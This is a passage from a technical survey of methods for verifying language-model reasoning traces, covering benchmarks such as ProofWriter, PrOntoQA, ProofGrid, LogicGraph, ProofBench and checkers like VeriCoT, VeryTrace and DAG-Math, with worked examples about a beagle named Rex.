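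In the open-world version, the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%, so scoring only its answers would have hidden most of its decline.

Tafjord and colleagues also asked the all-at-once model about each step of its own proofs separately. At depth 5 in the closed-world version, it wrote a correct proof and confirmed every step for only 13.8% of the questions, about half of those for which it wrote a correct proof. The iterative proofs don't have this problem because the model made each inference in them separately. They are a faithful record of the loop, but they don't show how the model arrived at any one inference.

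### Four ways to score the same trace

ProofWriter had to learn a special notation, but PrOntoQA, from which the Rex puzzle takes its form, lets a model write ordinary sentences. The grammar that produces the problems is so simple that a program can use it to turn each sentence of a chain-of-thought back into a formula. The program then tests whether the formula follows from the earlier ones, and marks a sentence wrong if it can't parse it. Translating freer prose into formulas is much harder.

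The program labels each step as strictly valid, broadly valid or invalid, as atomic or non-atomic, and as useful or misleading. Saparov and He call a step "canonical" if it is strictly valid, atomic and useful.

They then define four scores for a whole proof. The strict score accepts only canonical steps. The "skip" score also accepts useful steps that leave out an inference, and the "broad" score instead adds steps that need a stronger rule, such as combining two general claims into a third. The "valid" score accepts all of these. Here is how the four would treat some ways of continuing from "Rex is a beagle":

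| Continuation | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All beagles are dogs. Rex is a dog. All dogs are mammals. Rex is a mammal. No mammal is cold-blooded. Rex is not cold-blooded. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rex is a mammal. No mammal is cold-blooded. Rex is not cold-blooded. | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| All beagles are mammals. Rex is a mammal. No mammal is cold-blooded. Rex is not cold-blooded. | fail | fail | pass | pass |
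| All beagles are mammals. Rex is not cold-blooded. | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The second trace skips "Rex is a dog". The third combines two general claims, and the fourth does the same and then skips "Rex is a mammal".

Under all four scores, a proof passes if some chain of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if other sentences are invalid. The first trace would still pass all four if the model added "all mammals are beagles", which doesn't follow from anything, but its verified solution rate would be zero.

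Saparov and He ran 48 experiments on 2022 OpenAI models, with 400 problems in each. They varied the number of steps, the order of the rules and the names. Some problems paired real animals with true rules, some paired them with mostly false rules ("all mammals are cats"), and some used invented words such as "wumpus". The strongest model, text-davinci-002, was good at single steps. In the five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% invalid.

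The larger model was poor at planning. When Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof, they usually found a valid step that did not help reach the conclusion. In the Rex example, such a step might be "Rex has fur", from an added rule that all dogs have fur. The more steps the model took away from the reference proof, the less likely it was to return. On the hardest five-step problems, which listed the rules in the reverse of the order needed, it did no better than chance. Smaller models more often went wrong with an invalid step or a skipped inference. Nearly all of the larger model's steps were valid, so a step validity rate would have missed most of its weakness.

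Across the experiments, answer accuracy correlated with the skip and valid scores but had little relation to the strict and broad ones. Saparov and He infer that the most lenient score is the best measure of reasoning ability and that answer accuracy is an acceptable one. The correlation doesn't fully support this, because using it to choose among the proof scores treats answer accuracy as the standard. The correlation does show that the strict score rejects many proofs for omitting steps that people also omit.

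But the skip score doesn't distinguish unwritten reasoning from recall. A model that writes "Rex is a beagle, so Rex is a mammal" may have inferred that Rex is a dog without writing it, or may simply have learned in training that beagles are mammals. With real animals and true rules, the model did as well on five-step problems as on three-step ones, apparently because it had already learned some of the conclusions and skipped ahead. Invented words such as "wumpus" remove the ambiguity because the model has no learned facts about them to recall.

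### A proof language that fits in a prompt

Both datasets are now too easy to distinguish good models from one another, and they cover little of logic. PrOntoQA requires only modus ponens. Neither dataset requires a model to assume something for the sake of argument and see what follows, which mathematicians do constantly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried to test such reasoning with ProofGrid, which they published in its full form in May 2026.

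Most of its tasks use NDL, a small language for natural deduction that the prompt defines in a few pages. Let A stand for "Rex is a fish" and B for "Rex is cold-blooded". A proof that Rex is not a fish might look like this:

```
assert premise-1 := (A ==> B)
assert premise-2 := (~B)

assume A {
  B BY mp on premise-1, A;
  false BY absurd on B, (~B)
};
(~A) BY by-contradiction on (~A), (A ==> false)
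```

The arrow means "if … then", the tilde means "not", and "mp" is modus ponens. The block after "assume" supposes that Rex is a fish and reaches a contradiction. When the block closes, the supposition no longer holds, but the conditional "if A, then false" does. The last line uses this conditional to conclude that A is false. The checker keeps a list of the formulas that hold at each line and rejects any step that uses a formula missing from the list.

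The letters in the real problems have no meaning, so a model can't recall facts about them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also avoided very long inputs, because a model may fail on those only because it has run out of room. A few of the 15 tasks use equations instead of NDL. The tasks fall into four types.

Proof writing gives the model premises and a goal. The easiest set has 400 problems, most with no more than three letters. For 90% of the problems, at least one model found a correct proof of 36 lines or fewer.

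In **proof checking**, the model receives a finished proof and has to determine whether it is correct and, if not, identify the first error. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly judged about 51% of the proofs when only its verdict counted, and about 23% when it also had to identify any error.

**Proof masking** hides between 30% and 90% of the conclusions, rule names, assumptions and inputs in a correct proof, and the model has to fill them in. The scoring program checks the completed proof, so answers that differ from the original still pass if the proof is valid.

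**Gap-filling** removes inference steps from a proof and asks the model to reconstruct them.

Masking was much more sensitive to proof length than checking. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that small differences in reliability per step become large differences over a whole proof. If a model judges each step of a correct proof rightly 99.9% of the time, it will get through 60 steps without a mistake about 94% of the time. If it fills each mask rightly 99% of the time, it will fill 60 masks without a mistake only about 55% of the time. In practice, accuracy fell close to zero for most of the weaker models once the masked proofs reached 30 to 35 lines.

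In a harder group of tasks, the language has no named rules. Each step lists the formulas it rests on, usually a few, and passes if those formulas entail the new one. This removes the penalty for skipping an obvious inference, which made PrOntoQA's strict score so harsh, and is closer to how mathematicians write. The checker has to decide whether each entailment holds instead of comparing the step with a rule.

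### Forgiving slips and finding the first real error

A strict checker rejects a proof for a missing semicolon just as it does for a fallacy. On one problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct strategy in English, but its proof failed almost immediately. The proof treated "p & q & r" as "(p & q) & r", while NDL parses it as "p & (q & r)", so a rule for taking the left part of a conjunction gave the wrong formula.

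Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that repairs or ignores such slips. It first fixes syntax errors where it can, such as a missing brace or a square bracket in place of a round one. It then checks the steps in order, ignoring small errors in how rules are applied, such as when a model names the rule for taking the left part of a conjunction but correctly takes the right part. It stops at the first substantive error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the formulas available at that point, and records the error's type.

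On the easiest writing task, the forgiving checker raised scores by an average of 19 percentage points. The weakest model, GPT-4o, gained only 5 points because it seldom produced the right idea, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 6 because it made few small errors. A mid-ranked version of DeepSeek R1 rose from 21% to 60%. Its main problem was writing the proof down, but a reader who saw only the strict score might have concluded that it could rarely find one.

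Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the same task to show how poorly an answer-based benchmark separates models. MATH 500 is a set of competition problems scored on the final answer:

| Model | MATH 500 | Proof writing, strict checker | Proof writing, forgiving checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 23% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 60% | 94% |

The three models are within 4 points of each other on MATH 500 but up to 59 points apart on proof writing. Much of this contrast arises because they all score around 90% on MATH 500, which leaves little room to differ. A wide spread also doesn't show which ability causes it. DeepSeek 3.1 leads GPT-4.1 by 14 points under the forgiving checker and by 3 under the strict one, so the size of that gap depends on which mistakes the checker allows.

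People make that decision, even though a program carries it out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that a brilliant logician would probably make slips in a new language too, but they also point out that NDL is very simple and that following a few clearly stated rules is arguably part of reasoning. The forgiving checker still produces false fails. In an argument by cases, one model showed that the first case gives the conclusion and that the second is impossible. Most readers would accept this, but the checker rejected it because both cases have to end in the same formula.

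By the time of publication, the best models had already mastered the easier tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reaching 99% on the writing task. They did far worse when judging whether each of 50 long proofs was correct. These proofs ran from 720 to 987 lines, with assumptions nested inside assumptions, and nine of them contained a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% of its verdicts right, while GPT-5.4 got 48%. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 82%. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 at restoring masked proofs but worse at this task, so a model that is better at producing proofs may not be better at checking them.

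### When a model disagrees with itself

Having a program check thousands of steps also lets researchers compare a model's behavior across tasks. GPT-5 objected to a step in one proof because of an unstated removal of a double negation, then accepted a step with the same fault in another proof. Models also wrote proofs containing errors that they could recognize when shown the faulty inference alone, much as ProofWriter had failed to confirm steps in its own proofs.

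Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure this with an Epistemic Stability Index, or ESI. It compares two sets of a model's outputs, D₁ and D₂. For example, D₁ could hold the model's verdicts on single inferences and D₂ the proofs it wrote. An output in D₂ is incompatible if at least one output in D₁ rules it out. A proof would be incompatible if it used an inference that the same model had rejected. The index is:

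```
r   = (incompatible outputs in D₂) / (all outputs in D₂)
ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)
```

The index is 1 if nothing in D₂ conflicts with D₁, and 0 if everything does. The constant γ, which is 5 by default, makes the first few conflicts lower the index more than later ones. If 10 of 100 proofs are incompatible, r is 0.1 and the index is 1 − log(1.5)/log(6), or about 0.77, whereas 1 − r would be 0.90. If half the proofs are incompatible, the index is about 0.30.

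The two tasks must not give the model conflicting instructions or different information. The researchers must also choose D₂ without looking at the verdicts in D₁, because otherwise they could pick examples to produce almost any value. The formula also assumes that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, since otherwise a conflict could come from that variation alone.

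Even the strongest models tested were highly unstable on this measure, including on tasks where their accuracy was high. A grader therefore can't conclude from an invalid step that the model lacks the rule, since the model may apply it correctly elsewhere.

However, the index doesn't measure correctness, so a model that made the same mistake everywhere would score a perfect 1. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. Adding verdicts to D₁ can create new conflicts but can't remove old ones, so the index can only stay the same or fall as a researcher asks a model about more inferences.

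### Giving credit for every valid route

A checker like ProofGrid's accepts any valid proof but doesn't show how many other proofs a model could have found. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 problems, each with 2 to 19 solutions. In one example, the claim is that Emma can enter a vault. She might qualify with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and different premises support each route.

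They identify a route by the premises it needs. If S is a set of premises and G is the goal, S is a minimal support for G when

```
S entails G, and no smaller set taken from S entails G
```

If Emma's escort and the rule about escorts are enough to let her in, those two premises form a minimal support, because the argument needs both of them and doesn't need her PIN. Under this definition, the two entailment trees for Rex count as the same route, because they use the same four sentences in a different order. Comparing them with a single reference tree would have marked one of them wrong.

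Wu and colleagues generate each problem backwards to be sure they have every route to the conclusion. A program starts with the conclusion, picks one of seven basic forms of argument, and adds premises that would yield the conclusion by that form. It then repeats the process with those premises as the new conclusions, sometimes returning to an intermediate conclusion to build a second route to it. The program gives each new premise a fresh symbol to prevent accidental extra solutions, unless it deliberately shares the premise between routes. A language model then turns the symbols into a story about, for example, a clinic or a computer network, and an automatic theorem prover called Prover9 confirms that the logic is still intact.

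ProofWriter already came with all the proofs of each provable claim, though Wu and colleagues describe it as having one path per question and present their own benchmark as the first with a full list of minimal proofs for each problem. Their greater advance is in grading. A language model translates each written step into Prover9's notation, and the prover tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites and whether the premises used are enough for the goal. The grader needs the list of proofs only to measure coverage. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of proofs, while the best model judges reached about 87% and 84%, even when given the reference proofs.

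The models were prompted for as many independent solutions as possible. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96.1% of the problems but covered only 59.6% of the possible routes. Its coverage was 70.0% on problems with two to four routes and 48.5% on those with eight or more. OpenAI's o3 found a proof for 58.3% of the problems and covered 17.9% of the routes. When models failed, they often introduced an intermediate claim that led to the conclusion but didn't follow from anything.

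Wu and colleagues interpret the gap as a tendency to settle on one route early. That may be right, but low coverage is a less serious fault than a low success rate. Someone who wants to know whether Emma can enter the vault needs only one proof, and a model may stop after a few because a few are enough to answer the question. Coverage matters more when a reader wants to know what would still hold if one premise were false. For example, Emma can still enter by another route if the fingerprint scanner breaks.

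### Lean proofs as scored output

Natural deduction in a toy language is much simpler than research mathematics. To check research mathematics by computer, mathematicians use proof assistants, programs that check every inference in proofs written in a formal language, along with the definitions and theorems they rely on. The most prominent in work on language models is Lean, which has a very large library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib.

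The Rex problem looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem rex (Animal : Type) (r : Animal)
    (Beagle Dog Mammal ColdBlooded : Animal → Prop)
    (h1 : Beagle r)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Beagle x → Dog x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, Dog x → Mammal x)
    (h4 : ∀ x, Mammal x → ¬ ColdBlooded x) :
    ¬ ColdBlooded r :=
  h4 r (h3 r (h2 r h1))
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement of the theorem. The last line is the proof, which applies h2 to Rex, then h3 to the result, then h4. This line is equivalent to the six inferences in the first proof tree for Rex.

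Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) scores models on proofs of this kind. Its main test has 100 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, in subjects such as number theory, probability and algebraic geometry. The model gets each theorem in English and in Lean, with the proof missing. It has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and try out code. It may submit only one proof, and there is no partial credit.

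By the end of October 2026, four entrants had proved all 100 theorems. Three were general-purpose models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), and the fourth was AlephProver, a specialized system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were among those that had proved 99. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged under six minutes and 56 cents per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had shared first place on ProofGrid's easiest writing task, scored only 26%. The two benchmarks differ too much for scores on one to predict scores on the other, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and its successors shows that formal reasoning has improved quickly. The models that failed ProofGrid's unsolved tasks in May 2026 were from an earlier generation, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

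Low scores on Vals AI's test are harder to interpret than high ones. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored 16%, because it usually ran out of turns before it submitted anything. Such a score mostly reflects how well a model manages its turns. The pass-or-fail rule also gives no credit for a proof with one gap near the end, whereas ProofGrid's checker would record where the gap is.

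Another objection to Lean as a general test of reasoning is that a weak result may reflect unfamiliarity with Lean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a model needs long exposure to Lean's syntax and libraries before it can do well. A "step" is also very loosely defined in Lean, because proofs usually consist of tactics, commands that search for a piece of the proof automatically, and a single tactic can stand for thousands of basic inferences. The average share of valid steps already depends on how a grader divides prose, and it would mean almost nothing for Lean proofs.

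### What acceptance guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms it uses, regardless of the proof's length or author. In a first run with a spending limit, AlephProver reported proving all 100 theorems, but the check exposed a hole in one proof, so the system scored 99. With a larger budget, it proved the last theorem as well, at a cost of $113.

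People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone had typed h1 above as "∀ x, Beagle x", it would mean that every animal is a beagle. With a small change to the last line, a model could still prove the theorem and Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer be about the original problem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since anything follows from them. For this reason, Vals AI had Lean experts, including doctoral students, write the formal statements, and then had the statements reviewed a second time. A benchmark that leaves this work to a model risks scoring correct proofs of the wrong theorems.

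Readers also have to know how Lean defines the symbols in a formula. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. So "a − b = 0" means that a is at most b, not that the two are equal. A reader who assumes the ordinary meaning of the minus sign will misunderstand what Lean has proved.

The axioms need checking too. If a model could add "all dogs are pets" as an axiom, the false premise from the earlier example would pass again. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and Vals AI uses this list to reject proofs with added axioms or placeholders for missing steps.

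Even when a program checks the proofs, the scorer has to make choices. Vals AI, for example, at first rejected proofs that used native_decide, a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the small core program that normally checks proofs. Vals AI later accepted these proofs because its instructions had forbidden only new axioms, and the command doesn't introduce any. The change affected seven models, on one problem each.

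A program can check a proof without anyone understanding it. For one theorem in algebraic geometry, a system called Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory before stating the theorem. A user can rely on the result without reading those lines.

Lean also expands each proof into a fully detailed record, which its core program checks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare these records to compiled machine code and note that even experienced users seldom read them. Someone who wants to know why a theorem is true needs a version written for people. This version doesn't make the theorem more certain, since Lean has already accepted the proof, but it can let a mathematician follow the argument.

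## Turning prose into something a program can check

A program can check a Lean proof because the model wrote it in a language with fixed rules. Most reasoning traces are in prose, so researchers have built systems that either add structure after the model has reasoned in its own words or ask it for a format partway between prose and proof. These systems can handle questions about tax law or medicine that nobody has stated in Lean. But a second model usually does the conversion, and its mistakes can let a flawed trace pass.

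### From a paragraph to a list of checks

The usual method has four stages. A model extracts the claims in a trace and records which earlier claims each one depends on. It then translates each claim into an expression that a program can evaluate. A program checks the claims in order. Finally, the system reports the first failure and a reason for it.

Here is the method applied to the trace about school supplies, in which a model counted 62 pencils in six boxes of 12:

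| Claim | Rests on | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 rulers left | the problem | 18 − 4 = 14 | pass |
| 62 pencils | the problem | 6 × 12 = 62 | fail (72) |
| 12 pencils remain | 62 pencils | 62 − 50 = 12 | pass |
| 25 pens left | the problem | 40 − 15 = 25 | pass |
| 51 items | rulers, pencils and pens left | 14 + 12 + 25 = 51 | pass |

The report would identify the claim about 62 pencils. Arithmetic needs little translation, but ordinary sentences need much more and often rely on facts that the model never wrote down.

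### Supplying the missing premises

In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) translate each step into first-order logic and check it with Z3, a solver, which is a program that decides whether one set of formulas entails another. In their main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

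The system, VeriCoT, keeps a growing list of established formulas and treats each new step as follows:

1. A model translates the step. If it can't, the step is "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the list contradicts the step. If so, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the list entails the step. If so, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a model proposes extra premises from the problem, the document or common sense. The step passes if these are consistent with the list and let Z3 derive the step. If not, it is "ungrounded".

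For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his year of birth until someone adds a premise about how ages work:

```
for every person x and year y:   age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)
```

A human reader makes this assumption without noticing. VeriCoT writes it down, so a person or a model judge can decide whether to accept it. Few traces would pass without such added assumptions. On ProofWriter, whose problems describe small worlds in English, 45.2% passed with them and 3.3% without.

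Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to answer the questions and to run the checks:

| Questions | Right answers, all traces | Traces that passed | Right answers among traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

A pass is therefore good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, but adds little on the biomedical questions. A failure is much less informative, since most traces on tax law failed despite ending in a right answer. A trace can fail because a step is wrong, because the logic can't express the step, or because a model translated it badly. The last column counts right answers rather than sound steps, so it can't show how often a bad step passed.

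The model's revisions in response to VeriCoT's error messages mostly made its traces easier to verify. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the biomedical questions, the pass rate rose by 8 percentage points and accuracy by less than 1.

Even in the Charlie example, the formula differs from the sentence behind it. Most readers take the rule to fix Charlie's age to within a year, but the formula gives only an upper limit. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the model had claimed "at most 15". But an age of at most 15 is compatible with the premise above, which only limits his age to at most 18, so the step would be ungrounded instead.

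### A pass certifies the formula

A difference of this kind can also make an invalid step pass. Suppose a problem gives only two facts, that no mammal is cold-blooded and that Rex is not cold-blooded, and a model concludes that Rex is a mammal. The step is invalid, since Rex could be a parrot. Now suppose that the translator gets one symbol wrong:

```
Rex is not cold-blooded.      ¬ColdBlooded(rex)
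No mammal is cold-blooded.    ∀x (Mammal(x) → ¬ColdBlooded(x))    right
                              ∀x (Mammal(x) ↔ ¬ColdBlooded(x))    wrong
So Rex is a mammal.           Mammal(rex)
```

The double arrow means "exactly when", so under the wrong formula everything that isn't cold-blooded is a mammal. To test the step, a solver adds the negation of the conclusion, "Rex is not a mammal", and looks for a way to make all the formulas true at once. It finds one with the right formula, the parrot, so the step fails, but none exists with the wrong formula, so the step passes.

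The solver has made no mistake, because the last formula does follow from the other two, but its result doesn't apply to the English sentences. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the translated trace follows from the translated premises, but can't guarantee that the prose or the premises are correct. This error would also be hard to notice, because the wrong formula entails everything that the right one does, so every valid step in the original Rex puzzle would still pass.

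A translator can also hide an error by correcting it. A model translating "six boxes of 12 make 62 pencils" may do the multiplication itself and write 72. If it then adjusts the later lines to match, the program will check a sound derivation and approve a trace that contains a mistake. Comparing the final answers would reveal the change here, because the translation would end in 61 and the original in 51, but it would miss a correction that left the answer the same.

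VeriCoT deliberately supplies missing premises, so its results depend heavily on how those premises are checked. In the flawed Rex trace about pets, a model could add "all dogs are pets" as common sense. The claim is false but doesn't contradict anything in the problem, so only the optional model judge could reject it.

A translator can also add premises that contradict the problem. Suppose the problem implies that Rex is not cold-blooded, but the translator associates his name with dinosaurs and adds that Rex is a reptile and that reptiles are cold-blooded. The formulas now imply both that Rex is cold-blooded and that he isn't. If Rex is cold-blooded, then he is cold-blooded or blue. Since he is also not cold-blooded, he must be blue. The same argument proves any other claim, including that he is not blue.

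A solver reaches the same result more directly. If the premises are inconsistent, it can't make them all true together, let alone alongside the negation of a conclusion, so every step passes. VeriCoT guards against this by rejecting premises that are inconsistent with its list. It also tests for contradiction before entailment, so if an inconsistency got in, later steps would fail.

### Hiding the trace from the translator

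Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) designed VeryTrace to prevent one kind of hidden repair. A translator that has read the trace may leave out a rule in the problem that the trace breaks, which makes the trace look valid. One model therefore reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints, and another model then converts the trace.

The converted trace is a series of changes to a state, which is a list of variables with their current values. In a planning problem, the state might record a robot's position and direction, and a constraint might be that the robot must never enter square (2, 3). Each step has one of four types. COMPUTE steps calculate a new value for a variable, ASSUME steps bring in a premise, DEDUCE steps draw an inference by a named pattern such as modus ponens, and the CONCLUDE step gives the answer.

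A program checks that each step refers only to earlier ones. It also redoes the calculations and tests every constraint that the models wrote as an expression. A model audits the remaining constraints and all the deductions, one at a time. If any check fails, the model that wrote the trace gets a message naming the step and the fault, and tries again, up to five times.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 30 competition problems from AIME 2025, 300 robot planning tasks and CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships. The table shows results for a Qwen3 reasoning model, which also did the translating and auditing. Chain-of-Verification is a simpler method in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions.

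| Test | Plain answer | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Calculations checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 81% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 3% |

VeryTrace's advantage was largest in planning, where a program can follow the robot from square to square. On family relationships, the program had almost nothing to check, and VeryTrace did no better than the simpler method. On AIME, the gain over a plain answer was two problems. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 3.3% to 26.7% on AIME, but feedback from the Qwen model, which checked Llama's work and is much better at math, may explain the rise.

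Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with model audits to see what the checks contributed. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning grids, but rose by one percentage point on the smallest grids. This suggests that programs help most when a problem has many steps in which a model could lose track.

Accuracy after several rounds of repair measures the checker only indirectly. In a direct test on grade-school problems from ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These error rates are high for easy arithmetic, most of which a program can redo.

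Extracting the problem separately had only modest benefits over translating everything at once. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME and from 88.4% to 94.7% on small planning grids, but fell slightly on CLUTRR. Unsupported assumptions could also still get through. The second model is instructed to add any assumption that the trace states, and the audit of an ASSUME step checks whether the assumption is consistent with the problem. "All dogs are pets" is consistent with the Rex puzzle, so it could pass the audit.

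### Modules in ordinary mathematical language

Research mathematics often can't be translated into logic because formal libraries lack many of the definitions it needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* keeps the structure of a formal proof but not the formal language. A model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The model then checks each module in a separate call. Each call includes the module, any premises it inherits, and the statements of the results it uses, but not the rest of the proof.

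In one solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, for example, an early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but in the module the two statements are next to each other, and the checking model caught it.

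Another model, the calibrator, reads the objections, dismisses those that are trivial or that the rewriting caused, and matches the rest to places in the original proof. The process runs several times, and an error counts if any run finds it.

The Stanford researchers behind the method compared it with a judge that reads the original proof, using the same model for both. On the olympiad-level Hard2Verify set, both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The modular method did better on these too, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Both also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may be real errors that nobody has disclosed.

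The third test used 16 AI-generated proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%. About three-quarters of each method's objections were correct. With so few proofs, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Splitting up the work doesn't by itself explain the improvement. When a model checked the original steps of Hard2Verify one at a time, with the full solution in view, it needed six runs to find as many errors as the ordinary judge found in one. The rewriting evidently helps, but it also creates problems. Without the calibrator's judgement, the modular method did worse than the ordinary judge.

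The prompt forbids the rewriting model to "silently fix the proof". Another model call compares each module with the original, looking for claims that have become stronger or weaker and arguments that have been added or removed. Leaving out this comparison lowered performance only slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. Either the model seldom repaired proofs, or the comparison missed many of the repairs. Since models do all the checking, a pass is still a model's judgement and doesn't guarantee correctness.

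### Steps that lead nowhere

Some questions about a trace require only the links between its steps. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, prompt models to write each step in three parts: a justification (the "edge"), the earlier steps it uses (the "parents") and a single conclusion (the "node"). In a problem about the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k, one step looks roughly like this:

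```
Step 4
Edge:     The equation in Step 1 contains log(x − 1), and only
          positive numbers have logarithms.
Parents:  Step 1
Node:     x > 1
```

The steps form a graph of intermediate results, with the final answer at the end. The graph is "logically closed" if at least one later step uses each step before the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this property logical closeness, and they call a trace "perfect reasoning" if it is closed and its answer is right:

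```
perfect reasoning rate = average over traces of (closed × right)
```

Both factors are 1 or 0, so a single unused step brings the trace's score to zero. The measure separates right answers whose every step fed into the answer from right answers that came with detours or discarded attempts. A pass rate treats them alike. On AIME 2025, with 32 attempts per problem, the two scores gave very different pictures:

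| Model | Right answers | Right and closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some models get more answers right by searching, while their ability to reason without detours is about the same. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash think before writing its solution raised the scores to 64.0% and 35.9%, which is still a large gap.

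Length is another possible explanation. Correct traces averaged 30 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16 for GPT-4.1. If each step independently had a 3% chance of going unused, 61% of 16-step traces would be closed but only 40% of 30-step traces. The prompt also tells models to use every step later, so a low score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions. The format is probably not the main cause, though, since scores were comparable when other models extracted the links from ordinary chains-of-thought.

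An unused step is often harmless. In one trace of 33 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly found the area of a seven-sided figure but left eight steps unused. Two of them stated the order of points along a line, which later steps relied on without citing. Four were side remarks. Only the other two came from a change of plan, when the model worked out the areas of two triangles and then switched to coordinates.

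Closeness also doesn't test whether steps are valid or true. Zhang and colleagues assume that each step is correct and leave finding errors to other tools. The Rex trace about pets would count as perfect reasoning because every false claim in it leads to the answer. The sound solution would fail if the model had added that Rex has ears, because that step doesn't lead to the answer.

### How often the links are wrong

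Links that a model writes as it reasons may be more reliable than links that another model infers from prose. Zhang and colleagues had two models build 2,894 example graphs for easier problems, and kept only closed graphs with right answers. People checked 50 of these and found a fault in the links of one. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead extracted graphs from free-prose traces about grid puzzles. They checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 75.5% entirely correct, though they counted even a single missing premise as an error.

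If such errors were independent, a trace with ten inferences would have all its links right only about 6% of the time. Judging a single trace is therefore risky, but averages over many traces can be reliable even with a good deal of noise. The study's main measure, an efficiency score, varied by only 1.9% when Berdoz and colleagues tried six different models as extractors.

The score is a graded alternative to the all-or-nothing test of closeness. Imagine equal amounts of water entering the graph at every claim that has no premises and dividing equally wherever the links fork. H, the entropy, measures how evenly the flow spreads over the claims. If the trace has n claims and stating the solution takes m, then:

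```
efficiency = (log n − H) / (log n − log m)
```

Efficiency is close to 1 when the flow concentrates on about as many claims as the solution needs, and lower when it spreads over side issues. One model solved the same tents puzzle twice, once with a compact graph and once with a sprawling one, and both solutions count equally toward accuracy. Across the solved puzzles, efficiency was unrelated to the length of the trace (correlation −0.05) and moderately related to the share of claims that were true (0.33).

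A program decides which claims are true by comparing them with the puzzle's rules and solution. This check needs no judge, but it tests the claim rather than the inference behind it. If a model correctly guesses that a tent belongs in a certain square, the claim passes.

### From a solver's proof back to readable steps

Unlike prose, a solver's own proof is exact at every step, but hardly anyone can read it. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) worked with proofs that programs written in Rust meet their specifications. The tool Verus turns a program and its specification into formulas for the solver Z3. Programmers add hints to help with the proof, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop runs. For a short program that replaces the last item of one list with the contents of another, Z3's proof was 10,003 lines long. About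 82% of it was low-level detail, such as lines proving that a term equals itself.

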